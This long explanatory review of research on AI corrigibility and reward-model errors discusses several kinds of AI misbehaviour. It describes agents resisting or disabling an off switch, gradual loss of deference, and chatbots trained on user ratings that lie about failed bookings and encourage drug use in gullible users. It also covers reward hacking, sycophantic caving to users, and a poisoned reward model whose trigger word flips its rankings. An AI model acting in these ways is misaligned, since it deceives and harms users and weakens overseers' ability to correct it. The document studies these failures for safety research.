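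Now suppose the assistant wrongly puts the chance of a loss at 1%. By its estimate, paying at once is worth $980 and asking first is worth $990, before subtracting the cost of interrupting the owner. If that cost is $15, the assistant pays without asking, so the owner has no chance to correct its mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines agents that learn a person's reward function by interacting with them. If a programming error gives such an agent the wrong reward function, it can resist shutdown, ignore it or seek it out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a further weakness, which the creators of the off-switch game had already pointed out. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

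Christiano's act-based agent switches off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need to believe that she is right about the payment, so a mistake about the payment won't necessarily stop it from asking her. But it needs to predict correctly that she wants to be asked, which Christiano expects to be easy. He also thinks that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing one that does, and that predictors will get better at such judgements as they become more capable.

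### Learning the wrong rule about people

Yudkowsky objected, in a comment that Christiano reported on Arbital, that a predictor might learn the overly simple rule that people do and approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then fill in its own definition of "utility". For example, the assistant could learn that the owner approves whatever leaves the firm best off, a rule that fits nearly all her records. It might then calculate that the firm would be best off without her, and predict that she would agree.

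Christiano answered that this would be an objectively bad prediction. It looks comically bad to people, but perhaps only because people are good at predicting each other. He thought a capable predictor would also detect that the prediction was wrong, or at least uncertain. A present-day language model would almost certainly predict that the owner would refuse, which supports his view in this example. But this doesn't show whether the model would act on that prediction, or what it would predict in cases where the rule's consequences are less absurd.

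Ryan Carey, another commenter on the same page, accepted the crater argument only for some systems. If a system samples from the kinds of actions people take, an action near the good-enough ones may well be good too. If it searches for the action with the highest score, it is likely to find a maximum that nobody foresaw, which could be catastrophic. Suppose the owner splits about one bill in 500 into two smaller payments. An imitator would do so about as often, but an assistant that searches for the quickest way to pay without triggering a question might split every bill above the limit.

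The crater argument is therefore stronger for imitators than for approval-directed systems. Approval-directed systems also need either a limit on their search, such as a quantilizer, or a predictor that reliably gives low scores to actions that bypass the owner.

### The owner's own mistakes

Deference can only correct a system towards what its overseer wants, and she may be wrong. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). He treats the overseer and her deferential AI as a single agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of her true ones. She may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against her moral beliefs, or be careless with new technology that could change her, and the deferential AI will help her do so.

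Combining a partial model with deference ends well only if people's values themselves have a basin of attraction, so that people correct their own mistakes over time. But Dai argues that if they do, a system that starts with a distorted copy of those values might correct itself too, and deference would lose much of its special advantage. That follows only if the copy includes the habits by which people change their minds. A system that learned the owner's opinion of couriers but not her willingness to admit a mistake would have no basin of attraction.

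Replies on the same page were mostly about how permanent the mistakes would be. One commenter thought wrong preferences would be a disaster only if they became locked in, and that deference makes this less likely because people remain free to change course. Dai answered that an overseer with bad attitudes toward her own beliefs could lock them in with a deferential AI's help. If a system learned values directly, people might at least be able to inspect what it had learned and see the problem. Another commenter asked whether a society and its AI could reach several different stable outcomes through steps that everyone approved at the time. A small example is the owner who approves a 2% rise in the courier's price every quarter.

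### Partly learned deference

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, questions whether the basin exists for the system itself. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks, drag and poor handling, but the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will stop revealing problems long before the ship is ready, and the builder then needs a theory of how storms and rust differ from conditions on the lake.

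Gillen's equivalent of the storm is the situation of a system that has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it behaves as it does. Developers have no good theory of how today's training will affect a system's behaviour under those conditions. When they see a system disobey, they can train it on examples until it stops, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass their tests.

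He describes several ways deference could pass every available test and later fail. Suppose a system seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As it learns, it will stop consulting her. Or suppose it imagines her in such detail that it knows her blind spots. It could then avoid anything she would notice and still do things she would reject after reflection.

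Gillen thinks a mostly deferential system wouldn't report such a flaw because it could foresee its own changes little better than its developers can, and once it had rejected deference, it would have no reason to tell them. A commenter asked about the period in between, when the system has noticed the problem but still wants to help. Gillen granted that some changes might be gradual enough to allow for such a period, but expected most to be abrupt. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened the developers to a pastor who tries to stop the loss of faith.

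Gillen concludes from exercises of this kind that deference will almost certainly not survive the changes ahead. He admits that searching for possible flaws may lead him to overestimate the risk. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a clean test record, but his near certainty depends on guesses about the inner workings of systems that nobody has built.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. In 2017, Christiano wrote that his claim mostly concerned situations like those in training, and that learned deference could not protect a system against failures of its own learning. He hoped to address those failures with adversarial training, in which people look for situations that make the system fail. Yudkowsky would not rely on deference unless it was simple enough for people to formalise and check, since a more intelligent system might reconsider it and behave in extreme ways.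 Christiano expected deference to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a principle the system stops to reconsider.

### Ranking deference above everything else

If one score combines deference with everything else, a large enough gain elsewhere may outweigh it. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes to separate them. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a system scores its behaviour on five objectives, from most to least important:

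1. **Deference:** it waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. **Access to the off switch:** it doesn't change the chance that the switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness:** everything it tells the person is true.
4. **Low impact:** it leaves a range of other goals about as achievable as they would have been if it had done nothing.
5. **Task reward:** it does its job well.

The system takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights so far apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a breach of the safety objectives. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision with exact scores, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects.

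Developers would have to learn at least some of these scores from data, so a further theorem allows for error. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the total score and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the system's plan falls short of the best one. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off unprompted, lies or breaches the low-impact objective is then at most

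$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

where $C$ gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen.

Suppose the weights are 60, 40, 30, 20 and 1, each score lies between −1 and 1, and the mildest breach of low impact lowers the score by half a point. $C$ is then about 0.18. If every learned score is within 0.001 of its true value and the planning is perfect, the chance of failure is at most 11%. If the scores are only within 0.01, the limit rises above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the real failure rate could be much lower.

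The error limit must also hold in every possible situation. The paper's abstract describes Nayebi's result in terms of mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the largest error in any situation. The theorem would not cover a predictor that is badly wrong in one case in a million, even though its average error is tiny.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several decisions. Its conditions require the system to discount future rewards so steeply that a reward one step later counts for less than a ninth as much. The upper limit on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra step, and over five steps it reaches more than 7,000 times the error. Nayebi also represents gradual loss of human control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if none of the failures above occurs, the theorems limit the chance that the meter gets close to 1 within 100 steps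 only to about 99.5%, so they offer little protection against gradual loss of control.

Nayebi proves that deference alone doesn't guarantee good results either. To show that people benefit from a single decision, he assumes that the person always stops an action when her information suggests that stopping is better, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average. An owner who approves bills without thinking breaks the first assumption. The second may fail if the staff go unpaid when the assistant is switched off.

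If deference ranked highest, the assistant would wait for the owner's approval on all 50 payments a day. It wouldn't need to predict when she wants to be asked, but she would lose most of the benefit of having it. A designer could tell it to wait only when she would want it to, but the most important score would then depend on a prediction of her judgement. In the extended version of the paper, Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, which for a partial model is most of the original problem.

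### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would remove the other goals. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), he argues that any additional goal gives a system a reason to resist corrections that would interfere with that goal. A system whose only goal is deference would still do useful work, because the person in charge would ask for it. Harms thinks that deference is simple enough for a system to learn, and that it is almost the only useful goal that a system would have no reason to protect from change. A nearly deferential system should therefore help its developers make it more deferential. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect this to happen automatically in systems that developers train to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

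Some consequences are uncomfortable. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) say that such a system, if told to throw away all the food in a pantry, should not donate the good tins to a food bank, because that would serve a goal other than the person's control. It would also fail the standard if it refused to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Harms accepts that such an AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse and should answer only to wise people. Potham and Harms suggest technical limits on certain harmful actions, even when a person orders them, which would bring back some of the values that the proposal had removed.

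Even this system needs to understand the person. In another of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. If it closes the door by mistake, the person can open it again, but if it leaves the door open by mistake, the food may spoil. It therefore closes the door and tells her, in case she had an urgent reason to leave it open. To choose well, it has to know that spoiled food matters more to her than having to reopen the door.

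Nobody has shown that the proposal works. Potham and Harms describe experiments on models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, but report no results. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said there had been essentially no empirical work on it. He has since added warnings to *0. CAST* that his mathematical measure of deference "failed catastrophically" and that the basin metaphor has a serious flaw. A reviewer on the same page defends a weaker version, in which near misses are somewhat easier to recover from, but not reliably.

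### An assistant that asks before large payments

Suppose the owner tells her assistant to ask before any large payment. In the past she has queried bills above $5,000, so the assistant takes that as the limit, but she considers anything over $2,000 large. It pays $3,200 for van repairs without asking. She sees the payment on her bank statement and complains, and the assistant lowers the limit. Christiano's argument works well in this case because the assistant wanted to do what she meant, and one complaint was enough to correct its model.

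Then a courier offers a three-year contract at $450 a month. Every payment is far below either limit, but the total is $16,200, which she would certainly call large. The assistant signs without asking, and nothing on her bank statement looks unusual. It would cancel the contract if she objected, or explain it honestly if she asked, but neither of them knows there is anything to ask about. For this kind of error, $c$ in the earlier formula is close to zero, however willing the assistant is to accept correction.

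Her corrections may even make things worse. She notices every unnecessary question, but few of the questions the assistant should have asked and didn't. Suppose in one month it asks ten pointless questions and fails to ask ten important ones, and she discovers only one of those omissions. She will complain ten times that it asks too much and once that it asks too little. If the assistant gives each complaint equal weight, it will raise its threshold for asking, although its errors were evenly balanced. The next month it will ask fewer pointless questions and miss more important ones, and she will probably think it has improved.

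Random checks on payments that the assistant didn't ask about would help correct this bias, as they do for a predictor that is confidently wrong. The owner could also set rules that don't depend on predicting what she would call large. For example, the assistant might have to ask about every new supplier and any commitment that could cost more than $2,000 in total. Under the supplier rule, it would ask about the firm that cheated her sister, even though it knows nothing about the feud. But if that firm had quietly bought an existing supplier, the assistant would ask only if it predicted that a change of ownership matters to her.

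## Training experiments on which reward errors do harm

Christiano's case for imperfect predictors rests on the assumption that nothing searches for their mistakes, but training a policy against a reward model does search for them. Researchers can train small language models this way and measure which reward errors make the policy worse.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors ruin or slow training, others make no difference, and a few speed it up.

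### How training changes an answer's chances

A language model gives each possible answer an internal number called a logit, and an answer becomes more probable as its logit rises relative to the others. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, where the answers share no features, training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward of the policy's answers at that moment. Training therefore pushes up any answer that scores above the average, and pushes harder if the answer is already common.

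Suppose the company that makes the payments assistant trains it on a courier's bill that charges twice for one delivery. The assistant can respond in three ways:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with correct scores | Push if holding the bill scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 0.50 | 0 | −0.160 | −0.025 |
| Hold the whole bill | 0.45 | 0.6 | +0.126 | −0.0225 |
| Refuse only the duplicate charge | 0.05 | 1 | +0.034 | +0.0475 |

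With correct scores, the average is 0.32. Training pushes the mediocre answer up almost four times as hard as the best one, because the mediocre answer is nine times as common. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05. Training then pushes that answer down and pushes the best one up 40% harder than before.

An answer can get an upward push in training and still become less probable if another answer gets a stronger one. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer gets a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad ones get −1 and share the rest. The first push on the mediocre answer is eight times as strong as the push on the best answer, which is enough to make the best answer rarer. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time and then gets stuck, because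 that answer's reward is now almost equal to the average and the best answer is too rare to get much of a push. When the researchers scored the mediocre answer −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best answer.

Correct scores can provably delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough, but a rare best answer slows training with the faulty scores too. If its starting probability is $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most on the order of $1/p$ with the faulty ones. Making the best answer a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times only about threefold, although the real ratio may be larger.

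### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The most familiar harmful error gives a bad answer a higher score than the best one. If the reward model scores paying in full highest, enough training will produce an assistant that pays every duplicate charge. A bad answer can also do harm when it scores below the best one. If the reward model scores paying in full at 0.8 and the average score rises to 0.72, training raises the probability of paying in full at a rate of 0.04, but that of the best answer at only 0.014. The policy may then keep giving the bad answer for a long time before it shifts to the best one.

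An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the average. If paying in full is scored 0.2 instead of 0, the average rises to 0.42, which is still above 0.2, so training pushes that answer down. The exception is the best answer, since a low score would stop the assistant from learning it.

A beneficial error gives a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one, as in the last column of the table. In this example, the average true reward at first rises about 15 times faster with correct scores, because they immediately move the assistant from paying in full to holding the bill. The benefit of the faulty scores appears later, and the assistant needs only about a third as much training as with correct scores to give the best answer 90% of the time. If the company stops training early, the error leaves it with a worse assistant.

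The effect also depends on how similar the answers are, because in a real network, making one answer more likely affects others that share its features. Holding the bill and refusing the duplicate both require the assistant to notice the double charge, so learning the first may help with the second. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer need not delay learning the best one when the two share features. When their features conflict, the mediocre answer causes even longer delays and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one.

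### Errors on answers the policy rarely gives

An answer with very low probability gets very little push, however badly the reward model misjudges it. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on correct scores with one trained on scores that are wrong only for a set of improbable answers. The two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the starting probability of the whole set is no more than

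$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error, $B$ measures the size of the answers' features, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same group of answers.

If $\Delta$ and $B$ are both 1 and the policies may differ by 1%, the misjudged answers can have a total probability of just under one in a million at $T=1$. At $T=2$, the limit is about four in 100 billion. Each further unit of training divides this limit by about 22,000, because a small difference between the policies can grow exponentially. This is a worst case, and errors on rare answers may stay harmless for much longer than the short training that the guarantee covers.

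The catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues are correct except for a narrow spike at the worst state of the world. The spike would therefore have no effect at first on a policy that almost never goes near that state. Limited sampling adds some protection. In the main experiments by Shang and colleagues, a training run produced fewer than 80,000 answers, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never have come up. A company that trained on 100 million answers would see it about 100 times.

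The theory covers a single prompt, a much simpler model than a neural network, and training that accounts for every possible answer instead of a sample. So Shang and colleagues also tested their categories on language models.

### Choosing a reward model

The researchers trained four small models: two versions of Llama, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and one model each from the OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each against 13 reward models in turn, using almost 10,000 prompts and three runs per pairing. To measure the results, they treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as correct, and they did not use ArmoRM in training.

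Harm-aware accuracy is a new test of a reward model, meant to predict how much the policy will improve. It works like ordinary accuracy, except that when the worse of two answers gets the higher score, it ignores the error if that score is below the average that the untrained policy earns on the same prompt. If the average is 0.32, for example, and the worse answer scores 0.2 and the better one 0.1, the error isn't counted, because training would make both answers less likely. The rule can be too lenient, since the better answer may be one that the policy ought to learn.

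Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but neither predicted it well. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. For the larger Llama model, the reported averages give a rank correlation of about 0.14 with ordinary accuracy and 0.29 with harm-aware accuracy. For OLMo, the figures are −0.21 and −0.18, so more accurate reward models tended to produce smaller improvements.

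A developer would use such a test to choose one reward model. This table, calculated from the same averages, gives the share of the best available improvement that a developer would lose by choosing the top scorer on each test:

| Model in training | Loss with ordinary accuracy | Loss with harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 26% | 0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 16% | 22% |
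| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3% | 3% |

Both gains come from harm-aware accuracy moving the same reward model to first place for the two Llama models. It also moved that reward model to first place for OLMo, but the choice was worse there.

Neither test predicted the worst failure. A reward model from the InternLM family ranked answers correctly 82.8% of the time, the sixth best of the 13, and harm-aware accuracy also placed it in the middle. But training the smaller Llama model against it lowered the true score by 1.95 points, while every other reward model raised the score by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after this training chose the later ones less than 1% of the time. When the researchers used the same reward model to train OLMo, however, it produced the largest improvement of all.

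The harm therefore depended on the policy as well as on the predictor. Shang and colleagues suggest that both tests miss so much because a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and because the test may not contain the kinds of answers that matter in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public set of test questions, was an even poorer guide than accuracy on the training prompts. Harm-aware accuracy also uses the policy's average from before training, so it can't account for answers the policy produces only later.

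### Giving credit for half an answer

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea that some errors are beneficial on tasks that a program can check. They gave the Qwen model two instructions to follow together, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One scoring rule gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave one point only if the model followed both.

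When partly correct answers earned half points, the model learned the easy instruction and ignored the hard one. When they earned zero, it learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because it could improve only if fully correct answers turned up often enough by chance. Giving mediocre answers no points is therefore risky when the best answer is rare. Developers can repeat a failed run if they notice that it failed.

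The model's initial rate of following each instruction didn't fully predict the outcome. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rules tended to work. In some other pairs, one instruction started out much easier, but the model still learned both quickly with half points. The stricter rule failed in some of those cases.

### How much optimisation a reward model can stand

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the combined effect of all reward errors, before anyone had sorted them by type. Because human judgements would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labelled pairs to train smaller reward models, optimised policies against each of them, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

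They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small one's kept rising. The curves for the large model's score fit these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

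Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it began, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model and the method. With illustrative values of 1 and 0.25, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=2$ and returns to its starting value at $d=4$. Best-of-$n$ reaches the peak with about 150 answers and loses all the improvement at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the curves up to $n=60{,}000$.

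Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models trained on more comparisons before the true score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy overoptimised no more than a smaller one. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping early and did not raise the true score at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

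Bell-curve errors unrelated to quality would only slow the rise in the true score, so the fall shows that some of the errors are of a worse kind, such as heavy-tailed ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Strong optimisation leads the policy to answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial qualities largely decide the score. A fabricated proof, which is easier to write than a valid one, may then score just as well.

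*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of the answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

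The newest study asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model training as choosing among options whose true values follow a bell curve. Ignoring constants, the best possible improvement is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ options, and the best of many random options improves only slowly as their number grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 41%. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation raises the limit no further and risks exploiting errors.

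If the owner's records contain 500 comparisons, all relevant to the decision, the limit in this model stops rising once the assistant picks the best of about 2,700 options. A pseudo-genie that tried a million proposals against its copy of her judgement would have gone far past that point. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results.

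These studies all used a model to stand in for human judgement instead of measuring what people wanted. The stand-in had 6 billion parameters in Gao and colleagues' study and 70 billion in Aouad and colleagues', and Shang and colleagues mostly used ArmoRM. A stand-in can show when a policy starts to exploit differences between two predictors, but it can't reveal an error that both make. If both overrate confident prose, the stand-in's score may keep rising long after the writing has started to get worse for readers, so the real peak may come earlier than these curves suggest. These experiments also can't test what happens to a value that the stand-in lacks, and none of the stand-ins included anything like the owner's feud.

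### Several reward models at once

A developer can train several reward models and trust a high score only if every model gives one. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that such ensembles, and pessimistic scoring in general, can reduce overoptimisation.

An ensemble of reward models helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned the same error from the same data, all five overrate it 10% of the time, and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

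Pessimism can also penalize good answers that are unusual, because reward models tend to disagree most about unusual answers and pessimism takes the lowest score. By Shang and colleagues' categories, marking down a bad answer is harmless and marking down a mediocre one may even help, but marking down an excellent one can stop the policy from learning it.

### Rankings that flip when the wording changes

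Sensitivity to wording is one weakness that different reward models do seem to share. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes tests on four reward models, one of which other researchers had deliberately poisoned with bad training data. The experimenters took pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the answers meant.

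In the first test, they found the five words or word fragments in each answer that most affected the score and had GPT-4o reword the text there, repeating this up to 15 times or until the ranking flipped. In the second, they added a sentence to each answer, such as a warning that the better one might be harmful and an assurance that the worse one was safe. They tried up to five pairs of sentences. These are the shares of correct rankings that flipped on a set of conversations about harmful requests:

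| Reward model | After rewording | After added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53% | 76% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion | 31% | 27% |

The poisoned model also had a deliberately planted flaw. Adding a single trigger word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

These figures don't show how often an ordinary wording change would flip a ranking, because the experimenters kept trying changes until one worked. Some of the changes might also sway a person. In one example, a calm reply to someone who drinks to relax became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", which many readers would like less. A warning that an answer is misleading could reasonably make a reader more cautious. The Beaver model had ranked only 53% of the pairs correctly, so many of its correct rankings were probably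 close to guesses and easy to reverse.

But training also searches for wording that raises the score, by rewarding such wording over thousands of answers rather than by looking inside the reward model for sensitive words, as this test did. If a reassuring sentence at the end of an answer reliably raises the score, the policy will probably learn to add one. The study did not train a policy against these reward models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

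The experimenters could partly repair the scores without retraining the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, and learned a correction from the features that changed when rankings flipped. On the same conversations, this restored 81% to 100% of the rankings reversed by the added sentences, but only 21% to 65% of those reversed by rewording. For the larger Skywork model, the success rate fell from 81% to 69% when the added sentences were of a kind not used to learn the correction.

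### Training on ratings from simulated users

Reward models learn from paid judges, but a company could also train a chatbot on its users' ratings. The chatbot then has information about the person whose approval it is trained to get. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a chatbot might learn to use that information.

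They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, marked those that the simulated users liked or disliked, trained the chatbot on them and repeated the process. The conversations were of four kinds:

- **Therapy:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to hear encouragement.
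- **Booking:** the chatbot's booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** a user asks about a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

At first, the chatbot behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

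In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then had most of the therapy users reward good advice, leaving only 2% who were easily led and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify this minority from details about their character and gave harmful answers only to them. It still did so when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. The effect showed little sign of weakening at 2%, so an even smaller minority might have been enough.

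Such a policy would barely change an average over all users. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Any outsider who read one of the harmful conversations would easily see that the chatbot had mispredicted what was good for the user, but it had correctly predicted which answer the user would rate highly.

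The theorem that errors on improbable answers do little harm applies only if the scores are correct for all the common answers. It probably doesn't apply to this result, even though the original chatbot almost never encouraged drug use. The users probably also gave better ratings to slightly more indulgent answers, which the chatbot already gave now and then. Training could make those answers more common, then reward slightly worse ones, and reach extreme answers in small steps.

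The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, which in some cases made up 75% of the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some cases, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy and political conversations, it still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter had let through.

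These experiments don't show how common such users are or how real people would respond. The researchers chose which simulated users would reward harmful answers and instructed them to do so. In most of the tasks, the simulated user was also a copy of the model that became the chatbot, so training may have exploited quirks that people don't share. Developers have trained on real ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update withdrawn in 2025, but Williams and colleagues judged running such an experiment on real users too costly and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince human judges that wrong answers were right. Those judges were annotators, who had less at stake than someone asking a chatbot whether to take drugs.

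The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over longer conversations.

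## Experiments on drift in long interactions

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings got worse from one round of training to the next. A model's behavior can also change during a conversation, without further training, because the input for each answer includes the conversation so far. Researchers study this by keeping the model fixed and varying how much conversation comes before the answer they measure.

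An average over many conversations can suggest a gradual decline even when each failure is sudden. If an assistant has a 5% chance of suddenly going wrong at each turn, the share of conversations that have gone wrong climbs smoothly to 72% by turn 25. An owner can spot a slow decline in her payments assistant by comparing this month's payments with last month's, but a good month gives her no warning of a sudden failure in the next.

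### The same task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 language models the same tasks in two ways. In one task, the model had to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the first version, the model got all of this in one message. In the second, a simulated user asked how long the boy would need and then revealed the other details one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, the models averaged about 90% with the full instructions and 65% when the instructions came in pieces.

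The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, so gradual decline over a long exchange can't explain it. Laban and colleagues also compared the best and worst attempts at the same task. Spreading the instructions across turns made the best attempts only slightly worse but greatly widened the gap between best and worst. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a complete solution too early, and keep relying on it after the user had supplied the real details. A model that made a mistake usually didn't recover, much as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case for imitators, where one mistake can lead to errors at every later step.

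The payments assistant could fail in the same way. The owner asks it to settle the Hartley invoice, and it draws up a payment for the full amount. She mentions that she has already paid a deposit, and two messages later she adds that Hartley has changed banks. The assistant updates the bank details but keeps the original amount.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in these conversations because they misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lose any ability. They report that their method for correcting this misunderstanding considerably reduces the drop in performance. Their account overlaps with that of Laban and colleagues, who also found that models made wrong assumptions about what the user had left unsaid. If Liu and colleagues are right, the system mispredicts the user's intent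 early and gives that prediction too much weight later.

The simulated user only revealed the next piece of information. Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in real conversations, where people may never supply all of it. But a real person can also say that an answer is wrong or start again, which should prevent some of the failures.

### Arguing with a user who is wrong

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) measured how long 17 models kept a correct or assigned position when the user disagreed. The test used 500 scripted prompts, each leading to a five-turn conversation. In the debates, the user repeated the same disagreement each time without giving reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 turns, while a small Qwen model averaged 0.83.

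The Qwen model also changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate, so it went back and forth rather than moving steadily towards the user's view. When Hong and colleagues told it to reason as a third person called Andrew, it held its position longer, for an average of 4.02 turns.

*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that Hong and colleagues' design classifies each reply separately as for, against or neutral. A model could move slightly closer to the user's position each turn without changing sides, and the test would not detect it. The scripted user also never offers a good reason to change position, so the test can't distinguish a model that gives in from one that would sensibly update.

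*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns and scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 for clearly rejecting the user's claim to 0 for fully agreeing with it. A language model played a user with an unshakeable false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and wrote each challenge in response to the tested model's last reply. Each tested model faced 100 false claims and 100 stereotypes about groups of people. A conversation ended when the tested model collapsed, meaning it stated the false belief as its own view.

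| Model | False claims, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
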